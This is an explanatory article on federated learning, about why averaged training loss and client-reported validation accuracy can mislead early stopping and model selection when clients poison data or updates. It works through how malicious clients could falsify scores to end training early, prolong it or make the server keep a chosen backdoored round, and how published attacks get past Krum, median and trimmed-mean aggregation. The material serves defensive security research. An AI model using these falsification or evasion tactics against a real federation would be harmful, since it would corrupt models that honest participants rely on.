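# Why training loss and global validation accuracy are poor stopping signals in federated learning under data or model poisoning

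## How federated training is stopped, and how it can be poisoned

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or companies. In each round of training, a central server sends copies of the model to clients, which train them on their own records and send back the trained copies without the records. The server then merges these copies into one shared model, called the global model. Training can take hundreds of rounds, and the organiser has to decide when to stop and which round's model to keep.

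Organisers usually decide when to stop training by watching a number, called a stopping signal, from round to round. The two common signals are training loss, which measures how badly a model fits the examples it is learning from, and validation accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples not used in training. In ordinary machine learning, the organiser computes both on data it can inspect. In federated learning, it is mostly the clients who report these figures, and the server averages them, so a malicious client's figures are included along with the honest ones. The same client can also corrupt the model, an attack known as poisoning.

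### One round of federated averaging

The standard way to run a round is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2017. Soltani, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Federated Evaluation in Federated Learning*, lay out the steps. The server sends the current global model to the clients taking part in the round. Each client trains that model further on its own data, which gives a local model, and sends the local model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) back to the server. The server then takes a weighted average, parameter by parameter:

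w_new = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Here wₖ is the local model of client k, nₖ is the number of training examples that client holds, and n is the total over all clients in the round. Suppose three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, so their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If they return values of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 for one parameter, its new value is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.8. The server then sends the updated model to clients, and the next round begins.

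The weights come from the training objective, which Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) write in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* as minimising a weighted sum of the clients' average losses. If each client's weight is proportional to its amount of data, every example counts equally, as it would in centralised training. But the server never sees the data, so it generally has to trust the number of examples each client reports, nₖ. The malicious share, α, is the total weight of the malicious clients in an average. If five of fifty clients with equal amounts of data are malicious, α is 0.1, or higher if they overstate how much data they have.

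### Early stopping and the patience rule

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds. A sample configuration in Google's *Create a federated learning job* has the server stop after 1,000 rounds, regardless of the model's performance. Early stopping ends training sooner based on a stopping signal, usually with the patience rule.

The rule uses a metric, a minimum improvement δ and a patience P, measured in rounds. It keeps the best value so far and a counter that starts at zero. After each round, if the metric improves on the best value by more than δ (a decrease, if the metric is a loss), the new value becomes the best and the counter returns to zero. Otherwise the counter goes up by one, and training stops when it reaches P. An improvement of exactly δ does not count, at least in Lightning AI's *Source code for lightning.pytorch.callbacks.early_stopping*, which implements the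 rule for non-federated training.

The rule's main weakness, even when nobody has tampered with the loss values, is that it cannot distinguish a temporary plateau from the end of progress. In an example from the documentation of Flax, another machine-learning library, the loss over ten passes through the data, numbered from 0, is 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1. With a patience of 2 and a δ of 0.001, Flax stops at pass 7, just before the loss drops to 1, because it allows two flat passes and stops at the third. The rule as stated above would stop at the second flat pass, pass 3, before the loss reached 2. The same patience setting can therefore have different effects in different libraries.

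People use early stopping for three purposes, and a bad signal does different damage in each. The first is to save computation, which in a federation means the clients' electricity, bandwidth and time. The second is to choose which round's model to keep, since the last round is not always the best. An organiser can also do this without stopping early, by running every planned round and saving the model with the highest score. The third is to abandon a failing run. Lightning AI's code has separate stopping reasons for a metric that passes a divergence threshold and for one that is no longer a finite number. *Data-Free Early Stopping for Practical Federated Learning* (2026), which proposes a rule that needs no validation data, likewise distinguishes cutting off a bad configuration from trimming the redundant last rounds of a good one. A wrong signal can waste rounds or end training too soon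 in the first case, put a poisoned model into service in the second, and discard a run that might have recovered in the third.

### How the server gets its two signals

To produce the training-loss signal, each client computes the mean loss over its own training examples and returns it with its update, and the server averages these values. A reply to vikwal in *Not clear how loss distributed is calculated*, a thread on the forum of the open-source framework Flower, describes this as the replier's usual practice. It adds that clients may return any metric they like, so whoever sets up the training chooses the definition. Clients usually record this loss while training their local models, so the average measures many different local models, each on the data it was being fitted to, rather than the global model.

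Validation accuracy does describe the global model, and there are two ways to measure it. The server can send the global model to every client, have each client test it on held-out data, and average the accuracies they report. A two-client demonstration of OpenFL, another framework, works this way. Alternatively, the server can run the global model on its own test set. "Global validation accuracy" normally means the average of the clients' reports.

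That average depends on how the clients are weighted. If one client has 900 test examples and an accuracy of 0.9, and another has 100 examples and an accuracy of 0.5, weighting by examples gives 0.86, while equal weights give 0.70. The code in Flower's *Aggregate evaluation results* weights by examples. In *FLAM*, Stricker, Peregrina and colleagues (2026) found both conventions in published studies and argue that researchers should state which one they use, because the two numbers measure different things.

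Stricker and colleagues also show when the clients' average equals what a server would measure on the pooled data. If client k gets cₖ of its nₖ test examples right, its accuracy is cₖ / nₖ, and the weighted average is

Σₖ (nₖ / n) · (cₖ / nₖ) = Σₖ cₖ / n

which is the total number of right answers over the total number of examples. The client sizes cancel. For most other metrics they don't. In experiments with four clients, the averaged value of weighted precision (how often the model is right when it names a class, averaged over classes by size) differed from the pooled value by up to 0.39 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The gaps grew as the clients' own scores moved further apart. The remedy in *FLAM* is to have clients send raw counts, such as right and wrong answers per class, and let the server add them up before it computes the metric. That repairs the arithmetic.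 It leaves the matter of trust where it was, since the counts also come from the clients.

A server with its own test set would avoid that dependence, but servers often have none. Federated learning is used because the data cannot leave their owners. Stricker and colleagues cite patient and energy-customer records under European privacy law as examples. Soltani and colleagues say that assuming the server holds test data is a strong assumption, and impracticable in many scenarios. Public test data, where an organiser can find some, may not resemble the clients' data, which can also change as participants join, leave or collect new records.

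### Two implementations

NVIDIA FLARE, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit for converting existing machine-learning projects to federated ones, has a component dedicated to choosing the best round. In NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.app_common.widgets.intime_model_selector* (2022), each client's update includes a validation score, by default an accuracy, for the global model it received at the start of the round. The selector computes a weighted average of these scores. If the average is higher than any before it, the selector signals that the current global model is the new best.

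The weights are equal by default, so a clinic with 50 records counts as much as a hospital with 50,000. An operator can instead assign fixed weights to named clients, or weight by the number of local training steps, which each client reports itself. The selector leaves out a score if it is missing, or if the update has the wrong format, contains no data or belongs to a different round. The code does not check whether a score is true, or even whether an accuracy lies between 0 and 1.

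Another FLARE component, the controller in NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.app_common.workflows.fedavg* (2023), decides when to stop training. The operator gives it a target, such as an accuracy of at least 80, and optionally a patience. Training ends when the average of the clients' scores reaches the target or when patience runs out. The controller has no δ, so any rise, however small, resets the patience counter. By default it weights the scores by the clients' local step counts, as it does the model parameters, so a client that exaggerates its steps gains influence over both the model and the score. If any client returns no metrics, the controller drops the average for that round. A related controller for PyTorch, in NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.app_opt.pt.fedavg_early_stopping* (2025), follows a metric from the clients' training task unless the operator asks for the validation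 task.

Bitfount, a company with a platform for federated work on clinical data, offers a standard patience rule. Bitfount's *Federated early stopping* lists a metric, a patience and a minimum improvement called delta. The "modeller", which plays the server's role, applies the rule to a list of validation results from several clients, called "workers", and gets a yes or no. It is unclear from the documentation how the rule turns several workers' values into one decision, since no average, weights or test of whether the values are plausible is specified. The rule is optional. According to Bitfount's *federated_averaging*, training runs for as many iterations as the modeller specifies.

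Bitfount does document how it averages model parameters. The basic method in its *aggregator* is a simple arithmetic mean that weights every client equally. Bitfount advises against this method where participants don't trust one another, because it shares their outputs unencrypted. Encryption would keep the outputs private but would not make them any more accurate.

### Poisoning, and averages that resist it

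An attacker who controls a client can poison its data or its update. In data poisoning, the client corrupts its local training data, for example by relabeling all its handwritten 7s as 1s, and then trains normally. Raj P V and colleagues distinguish swapping chosen labels like this from shuffling labels at random, and describe subtler attacks that keep the labels correct and alter the examples too slightly for anyone to notice. In model poisoning, the client changes the update directly. It could compute an honest update, reverse its sign and multiply it by ten before sending it. This gives the attacker more control, because the attacker can choose every number the client sends, while a data poisoner can send only the update that training produces.

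Attackers can use either route for an untargeted attack or a backdoor. An untargeted attack, such as the reversed update, lowers the model's overall accuracy or keeps training from converging. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses. For example, a road-sign classifier might read every sign correctly except stop signs with a yellow sticker, which it reads as speed limits. A backdoor's attack success rate is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs that get the attacker's answer. If the classifier reads 95 of 100 stickered stop signs as speed limits, the rate is 95%. One attacker may also run many clients at once, which Raj P V and colleagues call a Sybil attack, and so raise α without recruiting anyone.

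Lying about a score is separate from all of these attacks. A client can poison the model and report its validation accuracy truthfully, or it can send an honest update with a made-up accuracy. What a stopping signal can detect depends heavily on which of these an attacker does.

The usual defence is robust aggregation, which replaces the weighted average with a rule that limits how far outliers can pull the result. Suppose five clients return 0.7, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 20 for the same parameter. The plain mean is 4.82, far from anything the first four sent. The median, the middle value, is 1.1. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest gives about 1.13. Both rules treat each parameter separately. Krum, another well-known rule, compares whole updates and keeps only one. With n clients, at most f of them malicious, it adds up each update's squared distances to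 its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and selects the update with the smallest total. In the one-parameter example, with f = 1, Krum also picks 1.1. All three rules rely on honest clients being in the majority and sending updates that lie close together.

Aggregating the parameters robustly does not automatically protect the scores. FLARE's model selector takes a weighted mean of the scores clients report, whichever rule merges the models, so an operator who switches the parameters to a median still chooses the best round by that mean.

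The assumption that honest updates lie close together often fails because client data are usually non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). In TensorFlow's *Federated Learning for Image Classification*, the average image of the same digit differs from one client to the next because people write differently. Stricker and colleagues tested a more extreme case, in which each client is the only one with examples of a particular class. An honest client of that kind may send an unusual update and report an unusual accuracy. A median or Krum can suppress its contribution as if it were an attack, and a server that sees only the reported accuracy cannot easily distinguish it from a client that is lying.

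## What averaging honest and corrupted scores does to a stopping signal

When a server averages accuracies from honest and malicious clients, the average can go up while the model gets worse for every honest client. Let H be the mean accuracy of the global model on honest clients' data, M the mean accuracy that malicious clients report, and α the malicious share. The server sees

A = (1 − α) · H + α · M

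If H falls by h in a round while M rises by m, then A changes by α · m − (1 − α) · h. The average therefore rises whenever

α · m > (1 − α) · h

The malicious gain must exceed nine times the honest loss at α = 0.1, but only two and a third times at α = 0.3. Because M can rise by at most 1 over a whole run, the largest fall in honest accuracy that leaves the average no lower is α / (1 − α), which is 11 percentage points at α = 0.1 and 43 at α = 0.3. The derivations and numerical examples in this section are new calculations from the definitions. Published findings appear with their sources.

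### Truthful scores on poisoned data

Malicious clients can cause this without lying. Suppose a model classifies handwritten digits, and malicious clients with α = 0.3 hold only 7s, all relabelled as 1s. They train on some of these examples, test the global model on the rest, and truthfully report how often it agrees with their labels.

| Round | Honest clients' accuracy | Malicious clients' accuracy on their own labels | Average the server sees |
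|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.590 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.659 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.728 |

Each round, the malicious clients add 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.09 to the average and the honest clients subtract 0.7 × 0.03 = 0.021, so the average rises by 0.069. Because it improves every round, a patience rule doesn't stop training. Selecting the model with the highest average gives the one from round 3, which is the worst of the three for honest clients. A rule that stops training when the average reaches 0.70 also stops at round 3, although honest clients had passed 0.70 in round 1.

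The drop in honest clients' accuracy looks small because it falls on one digit. Suppose honest clients hold all ten digits in equal numbers, and the model's accuracy on every digit except 7 stays at 0.80. If it reads 80% of their 7s correctly in round 1, 50% in round 2 and 20% in round 3, each 30-point drop lowers their overall accuracy by only 3 points. Plain averaging would push the model toward misreading 7s. If the averaging weights are proportional to each client's amount of data, malicious clients hold 30% of all examples as mislabelled 7s and honest clients hold 7% as correctly labelled 7s, so about 81% of the 7s in the federation are mislabelled.

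The distribution of the malicious clients' data matters as much as α. If they hold only the relabelled class and honest clients hold C classes equally, honest clients lose 1/C of a point for every point the malicious clients gain, and the average rises once α exceeds 1/(C + 1). This threshold is about 9% for ten classes and 1% for a hundred. If the malicious clients hold the same mix of digits as everyone else and relabel only the 7s, their gain equals the honest clients' loss, and the average rises only if α is above one half. At α = 0.3 the average falls, but at 40% of the rate at which the honest clients' accuracy falls. A patience rule would still work there, because it stops training when the score fails to improve, however slowly the score falls.

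Clients that poison the model can still report truthful scores, and the likely error is then the opposite one, stopping too early. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) simulates training for banking and healthcare with 20 clients, five of which compute an honest update, reverse its sign and double it. If all the honest updates were identical, the plain average would be 0.75 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.25 of an honest update, so the model would move in the right direction at a quarter of the speed. Accurate scores would then show slow progress, and a patience rule with a large δ could end training long before the model had finished learning.

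### Training loss

Training loss splits the same way, because the weighted sum that federated training minimises includes the malicious clients' losses. This sum is (1 − α) · F_H + α · F_M, where F_H is the honest clients' mean loss and F_M is the malicious clients' mean loss. When F_H rises, the total still falls if α × (fall in F_M) exceeds (1 − α) × (rise in F_H).

Training tries to reduce the corrupted loss, while the server only monitors the corrupted accuracy. Suppose training reaches the model that is best for honest clients. F_H is then at its minimum and can only rise, but F_M can usually still fall. The total therefore still has a slope, and the next small step follows it. From then on, a falling training loss measures how well the model is learning the attack.

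The figures that clients send are even less informative than this, since they usually describe local models. A client whose every example is a 7 labelled "1" may well report the lowest loss in the federation, because a model that always answers "1" has almost no loss on that client's data. A client that trains honestly and then reverses its update reports the loss of a model it never sends.

Checking each client's loss separately may not expose the attacker. *Defending Against Diverse Attacks in Federated Learning Through Consensus-Based Bi-Level Optimization* (2024) describes a hypothetical case in which a label-flipping client has more data than an honest one. The attacker's model does far worse on the relabelled class but better on all the others, so its average loss can be equal to or lower than the honest client's, and only the per-class losses reveal the attack.

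### Invented scores against a patience rule

A client can also make up its score. *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) assumes that malicious clients may corrupt the validation data they contribute as well as their updates. *FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "validation integrity dilemma" for the risk that clients who check models will send false reports.

If corrupted clients hold a fraction α of the averaging weight and can report any accuracy from 0 to 1, they can put the average anywhere in a band of width α. With α = 0.2 and an honest accuracy of 0.70, that band runs from 0.56 to 0.76, which is enough to end training early, prolong it, or choose which model the server keeps.

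To end training early, dishonest clients can report 1.0 in one round and 0 from then on. The average then drops by 0.2, and the inflated average remains the best so far. With δ = 0.001, honest accuracy would have to rise by more than 0.201 / 0.8, about 25 percentage points, to beat it. If honest accuracy rises by one point a round and patience is 10, training stops after a gain of only ten points. Dishonest clients can also cancel the honest gains, which is less conspicuous. An honest rise of 0.01 adds 0.008 to the average, so they lower their own score by 0.04 a round, for example from 0.70 to 0.30 over ten rounds, and the average stays flat.

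Dishonest clients can also prolong training after honest scores have levelled off and it ought to stop. They start by reporting a score of 0, then raise it by slightly more than δ/α, here 0.005, each time patience is about to run out. Each increase lifts the average by slightly more than δ and resets the counter. They can do this up to about α/δ times, or 200 in this example, before their score reaches 1.0. At one increase every ten rounds, that adds about 2,000 rounds, twice the whole run in the Google configuration mentioned earlier. A fixed maximum number of rounds would cut this short. The FLARE controller's patience rule has no δ, so the α/δ limit does not apply there.

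Malicious clients can influence which round's model is selected by reporting an accuracy of 1.0 for the round they want and 0 for all others. If α is their share of the averaging weight, their chosen round is selected when the average accuracy honest clients report for it is within α / (1 − α) of the best round's, or within 25 percentage points at α = 0.2. In FLARE, each client receives the global model before scoring it, so an attacker could test a backdoor in each round's model and report 1.0 for the round where it works best.

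No published experiment seems to have tested false scores against a patience rule, so it is uncertain how well these strategies would work in practice. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) simulates a client that manipulates its reported loss, and detects the manipulation by looking for abrupt spikes, which a rise of 0.005 every ten rounds would hardly produce. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) describes a system that judges the global model by the mean of clients' reported losses and returns to an earlier checkpoint if that mean grows by more than a set factor. Since a loss has no upper limit, a single dishonest client could trigger the return unless something else filtered the reports.

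### The median of client scores

Replacing the mean with a median works well in the digit example, provided the honest clients' scores are similar. With seven honest clients and three malicious ones, the median falls with the honest scores from 0.80 to 0.77 and then 0.74, and the patience counter starts counting.

The median works less well when honest scores differ. Suppose five honest clients report accuracies of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, whose median and mean are both 0.70, and two corrupted clients report 1.0. The median of all seven scores is 0.80 and the mean is 0.786, so the median is slightly further from the honest value. A trimmed mean that drops one or two scores from each end also gives 0.80. The median's main advantage is that it ignores how extreme a value is, but this helps little here because an accuracy can't exceed 1. For losses, or for accuracies that nobody checks against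 that limit, the median is far safer than the mean.

Two clients that falsely report high scores move the median up one place in the ranking of honest scores. The size of that shift depends on the gap to the next honest score, and non-IID data widen those gaps. If the five honest scores were 0.68, 0.69, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72, the same two clients would move the median only from 0.70 to 0.71, while the mean would still be 0.786.

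Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, give the general form of this dependence. They study the aggregation of model updates, but their definition also covers single numbers such as scores. A rule is robust to f malicious clients out of n if its squared error, measured from the honest mean, is at most κ times the honest clients' variance. For the median they list

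κ = 4 · ((n − f) / (n − 2f))²

With n = 7 and f = 2, κ is about 11. The guarantee is loose, allowing an error of up to 0.47 for the widely spread scores, where the actual error was 0.10. But it shrinks in proportion to the spread, to 0.047 for the close scores. No rule removes this dependence on the spread altogether. Chen and colleagues prove that a rule designed to tolerate f̂ malicious clients cannot have a κ below f̂ / (n − f − f̂) when f is no larger than f̂. If f is larger, the error can be arbitrarily bad. An organiser who trims scores therefore has to guess the number of malicious clients, and guessing too high also does harm because it raises the minimum κ.

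A stopping rule reacts to changes in the signal, so the range over which lying clients can move it matters more than any constant error. In the widely spread example, two lying clients can gradually move the median from 0.6 to 0.8 by raising their reported scores from 0 to 1.0. With δ = 0.001 and patience 10, this can still add about 2,000 rounds. In the close example, the median can move only from 0.69 to 0.71, which adds about 200 rounds. The median can also miss real damage. If only two of seven honest clients have any examples of the digit 7, their accuracy can collapse without moving the median.

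### Noise when few clients report

Scores from a sample of clients are noisy even if every client is honest. If clients' accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.15, the mean of ten randomly chosen clients has a standard error of about 0.047, and the mean of a hundred about 0.015. Both are much larger than a δ of 0.001. A sample that scores high by chance can set a record that better models later fail to beat, which ends training too soon, while a series of small chance improvements on the record can prolong training.

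Kuo, Thaker and colleagues (2022), in *On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning*, measured the effect of this noise on a related problem, choosing settings such as the learning rate. On four image and text datasets, they trained models with 16 candidate settings, had the server choose one using scores from a few clients, and then measured the chosen model's error on all validation clients. Sampling few clients raised the median error by up to 8% on CIFAR-10 and up to 2% on the other datasets. About 100 clients gave results close to those of a full evaluation. Small samples did less harm when they reshuffled the validation data to make clients more alike, and when every client reported, the differences between clients had no effect.

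Which clients report can matter more than how many. Kuo and colleagues also made clients more likely to report when the model did well on their data, as might happen if owners of better phones take part more often. On CIFAR-10, with few clients sampled, the winning settings then had an error of 90%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Some settings had no errors on a few clients but did badly overall. The effect on the server was much the same as if some clients had reported false scores, although all of them reported honestly.

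They also tested Hyperband and BOHB, two tuning methods that train many candidates briefly and drop the weak ones early. With exact scores, one of the two was the best of four methods on every dataset. When the scores came from 1% of clients and had random noise added for privacy, that method became the worst on each dataset. Hyperband and BOHB choose between runs and do not decide when one run should end, so the result doesn't apply directly to a patience rule, but it suggests that decisions based on many early, noisy comparisons are fragile.

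Sampling also makes α vary. If 10% of a large population is malicious and the server samples ten clients a round, about 7% of rounds include three or more malicious clients. In those rounds α is at least 0.3, and one such round is enough to set a false record.

### Measuring without mixing

A server with its own test set can ignore reported scores but must still trust the test examples. Suppose it builds the set from samples that clients volunteer, and a share β of them carries the attacker's labels. The score is then (1 − β) × clean accuracy + β × accuracy on the attacker's labels, which is the original formula with β in place of α. If three of ten equal contributors in the digit example are malicious, the server calculates the same misleading scores of 0.590, 0.659 and 0.728. Unlike with client reports, however, the attacker cannot change β from round to round, and staff can inspect the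 examples and notice that the digits labeled 1 are actually 7s.

If the server scores the model on a clean test set, it doesn't have to average honest and corrupted scores. If the set resembles the honest clients' data, the server gets 0.80, 0.77 and 0.74, and a patience rule starts counting in round 2. Public data may work even if it doesn't match the clients' data perfectly. Kuo and colleagues found that when client scores were very noisy, settings chosen on a seemingly unrelated public dataset could be better than ones chosen from those scores.

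A clean score still misses some attacks. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), the global model performed well on validation data although an attacker had taught it to misclassify a chosen example. A clean curve shows whether the model is improving, but not how good it could have been. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a provider whose model could have reached 85% but reaches only 78% to 82% because of an attack. With no benchmark for the task, the provider assumes that is the best possible result.

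Participants can also avoid mixing honest and corrupted scores by each deciding for itself when to stop. *Personalized and Resilient Distributed Learning Through Opinion Dynamics* (Ballotta, Bastianello and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a network without a server, where 100 participants learned to classify handwritten digits by exchanging models with their neighbours. Ten malicious participants added random noise to the models they sent. Each honest participant tracked its accuracy on its own training data, averaged over 20 iterations. After 20 iterations without improvement, it stopped updating its model and went back to its best version.

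This rule was added because several participants overfitted their local data during long runs under attack, which had not happened without attackers. At its best setting, the proposed method, in which participants partly discount what neighbours send, still beat both ordinary collaboration and training alone. But early stopping made the results of ordinary collaboration slightly worse. Attackers could not falsify the signal, but their noise still reached the models it measured. Local training accuracy is also a weak guide to how a model performs on anyone else's data.

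### How large α is in practice

The examples so far use malicious shares of 10% to 30%, which Shejwalkar and colleagues argue are unrealistic for large deployments. They put the practical maximum at 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, whereas earlier studies of untargeted attacks assumed 20% to 50%. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so to control a quarter of its clients an attacker would have to buy or break into 250 million phones, avoid detection and keep up with changes to the app.

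The formulas bear them out. The table assumes δ = 0.001, patience 10 and scores between 0 and 1.

| Malicious share α | Largest fall in honest accuracy the average can hide (percentage points) | Extra rounds liars can force |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1% | 1 | about 100 |
| 10% | 11 | about 1,000 |
| 20% | 25 | about 2,000 |
| 30% | 43 | about 3,000 |

Malicious clients can usually do little to inflate the average reported accuracy in phone-scale systems that check that accuracies lie between 0 and 1. If 0.1% of clients are malicious and the server samples 50 per round, about 95% of rounds include none of them. Most of the others include one, so α is 0.02, and if honest accuracy is 0.80, that client can raise the average by only 0.004. One client in 50 can still badly distort an average of reported losses, because it can report a loss of a million.

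Other estimates are higher. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) treats up to 5% as realistic for data poisoning and up to 1% for model poisoning. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) argue in *Fake or Compromised?* that the realistic percentage depends on how easily an attacker can create clients. Studies of well-protected systems such as Gboard assume that fewer than 1% of clients are compromised, while studies of fake clients assume more than 10%. Mozaffari and colleagues consider fake clients a realistic threat on less secure platforms, where one computer can emulate many phones.

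Cross-silo federations, whose members are organisations, have between 2 and about 100 members, all of whom usually take part in every round. With equal weights, even one malicious member therefore holds 10% of the total weight in a group of ten hospitals and 20% in a group of five. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue, however, that model poisoning is impractical here, because members are under contract and an attacker would have to control their professionally maintained systems for a long time. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* rules it out on similar grounds. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) agrees that such attacks are harder, but leaves the question of what a realistic one would look like to future work.

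Recent simulations nonetheless assume large shares of malicious members. *XFED* (2026) tests up to 30% in a cross-silo setting, and the banking and healthcare simulation described above has 25%. These shares are assumptions chosen to test defences, and they don't show how often members turn malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that data poisoning had no impact across silos, but in their tests a small percentage of the silos' users, such as bank customers, passed bad data to honest institutions. A dishonest institution is a separate case, and could send a false score without hacking anything. The average can also mislead without malice, since a hospital whose software swaps two diagnosis codes would truthfully report rising accuracy as the model learned the hospital's mistake.

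Shejwalkar and colleagues' results also provide little evidence about stopping, because their measure of an attack's impact compares the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round with and without the attack. This assumes that the organiser can tell which round that was, and so already has a stopping signal that the attack has not corrupted.

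## Experiments with attacks that lower accuracy

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) ran the most direct test of whether a server can escape poisoning by keeping the model from a better round. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, published at USENIX Security in 2020, they attacked three robust aggregation rules and compared the last round's model with the best one. Newer attacks have surpassed theirs, but the later studies discussed below don't repeat the comparison.

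The experiments simulated 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, training a neural network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Training ran for 2,000 rounds, and every client took one training step in each round. The data were moderately non-IID. Each digit had its own group of ten clients, and an image had a 50% chance of going to its digit's group. The results are averages over 50 runs.

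### How the attack gets past robust aggregation

For each parameter, the attacker works out whether honest training would raise or lower it in the current round, then pushes it the other way. Against a trimmed mean or a median, the malicious clients do this by sending values just above the highest honest value or just below the lowest.

Suppose a parameter stands at 5, and eight honest clients return 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Their mean is 4.5, so the parameter should fall. Two malicious clients each send 9. A trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest values discards both 9s, but it also discards the honest 1 and 2, and the rest average 5.5. The median of all ten values is also 5.5. Both rules therefore raise the parameter, even though each averages only honest values. The size of this shift depends on how widely the honest values are spread, which may be why the attack on these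 two rules did more damage as the data became more non-IID.

Attacking Krum requires a different method, because Krum selects a single client's model, the one with the smallest total distance to its nearest neighbours (78 in this experiment). The attacker builds one bad model by moving the current global model in the direction opposite to honest training, and the other 19 malicious clients send near-copies of it. The copies add almost nothing to the bad model's total distance, so nearly all of it comes from 59 honest neighbours, while an honest model's total includes 78 sizeable distances. The attacker starts with a large step and halves it until Krum selects the bad model, which then becomes the global model.

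In the full-knowledge version of the attack, the attacker sees every honest client's model. In the more realistic partial-knowledge version, the attacker has only what the 20 malicious clients have. These clients first train honestly, and the attacker uses the average of their models to guess whether each parameter is about to rise or fall. In one test with 100 clients, this guess was right for 76% of parameters. Against a trimmed mean or median, the attacker then sends values three to four standard deviations from that average, where few honest values should lie.

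### Last round against best round

The table gives the share of test images that the model misclassified. The first figure in each cell is for the model from the last round, and the second is for the model from the round with the lowest test error.

| Aggregation rule | No attack | Label flipping | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.11 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.75 / 0.69 | 0.77 / 0.70 |
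| Trimmed mean | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.14 / 0.12 | 0.23 / 0.18 |
| Median | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.16 / 0.06 | 0.28 / 0.11 | 0.32 / 0.32 |

Even when Fang and colleagues used the model from the round with the lowest test error, the partial-knowledge attack raised that error from 0.10 to 0.69 under Krum, from 0.06 to 0.12 under the trimmed mean and from 0.06 to 0.11 under the median. Choosing the round this way favours the defender, because a real server couldn't select by test error. In these runs, no rule that only chooses among the rounds' models could have found one with a lower test error, whatever signal it used.

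The benefit of choosing a good round varies a lot with the aggregation rule and the attack. Under Krum, it recovers almost no accuracy because every round's model is bad. Under the median, it removes 17 of the 22 percentage points of error that the partial-knowledge attack added and all of the damage from label flipping, but does not help against the full-knowledge attack.

The server needs a trustworthy score to get the benefit. By the formula for mixed scores in the previous section, malicious clients with 20% of the weight can make the server choose a round up to 25 points worse than the best. The median's last round was only 17 points worse than its best, so malicious clients could have made the server keep the last round by lying about their accuracy.

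The comparison covers only one model on one easy dataset, and its 20% share of malicious clients is high for a large deployment. In related tests on MNIST, the attack was effective only when more than about 10% to 15% of clients were malicious.

### Why a rollback rule never triggered

Fang and colleagues also considered having the server return to an earlier round when training error, the share of training examples the model gets wrong, rises unusually. They ruled this out because, when they attacked every round, training error kept falling until the model converged.

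The earlier example suggests why. If the parameter had stood at 10 instead of 5, honest training would have moved it to 4.5 and the attacked rule to 5.5, which is nearly as good. The attack has little effect while honest clients agree on a large move, but it dominates once their moves become small compared with the spread of their values. A model under this kind of attack would improve, slow down and plateau too early, with no sudden rise in error for a rollback rule to detect. Since the attack began in the first round, the server also had no attack-free rounds for comparison. A patience rule based on training error would have stopped training at the plateau and kept the poisoned model.

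It is not clear how this fits with the median results, where the test error was 0.11 in the best round and 0.28 in the last. The model must have become worse on test images or fluctuated a lot. If training error didn't rise over the same rounds, it did not reflect a 17-point drop in accuracy that clean images would have revealed.

A rollback rule might do better against an attack that starts suddenly halfway through training, but Fang and colleagues did not test that. They attacked varying shares of randomly chosen rounds and found that attacking more rounds did more damage.

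### Label flipping early and late

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) studied the timing of a simpler attack. Their malicious clients relabelled every image of one class as another, such as dogs as cats. They simulated 50 clients with IID data, using CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Five clients took part in each of 200 rounds, and the server used a plain average. Besides overall test accuracy, they measured source-class recall, which in this example is the share of dog images that the model still labels as dogs.

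With 40% of clients malicious, overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 78.3% to 74.4%, while recall for dogs fell from about 69% to zero. Dogs make up a tenth of the test images, so, as with the relabelled 7s earlier, this loss of recall alone would lower overall accuracy by only about 6.9 points. The actual drop was 3.9 points, so the model must have regained about three points on other classes.

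With 10% of clients malicious, recall fell by 6.1 points for dogs, rose by 3.0 for cats, and stayed almost the same for the other classes. Together, these changes lower overall accuracy by about 0.3 points, so the attack would be hard to notice from overall accuracy alone, even if the server had a perfectly clean test set.

Tolpegin and colleagues tested the timing of attacks by letting malicious clients take part either only before round 75 or only from round 75 on. They chose that round because accuracy was improving more slowly by then. After early poisoning, source-class recall recovered quickly and ended at roughly the same level as without an attack, though a few CIFAR-10 runs needed another 50 to 100 rounds to converge.

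Late poisoning also wore off quickly whenever fewer malicious clients took part, but training could end before that happened. The final model therefore depended heavily on who took part in the last few rounds:

| Relabelling | Source-class recall, at least one malicious client in the last round | Source-class recall, none in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Dog as cat (CIFAR-10) | 57.5% | 73.1% |
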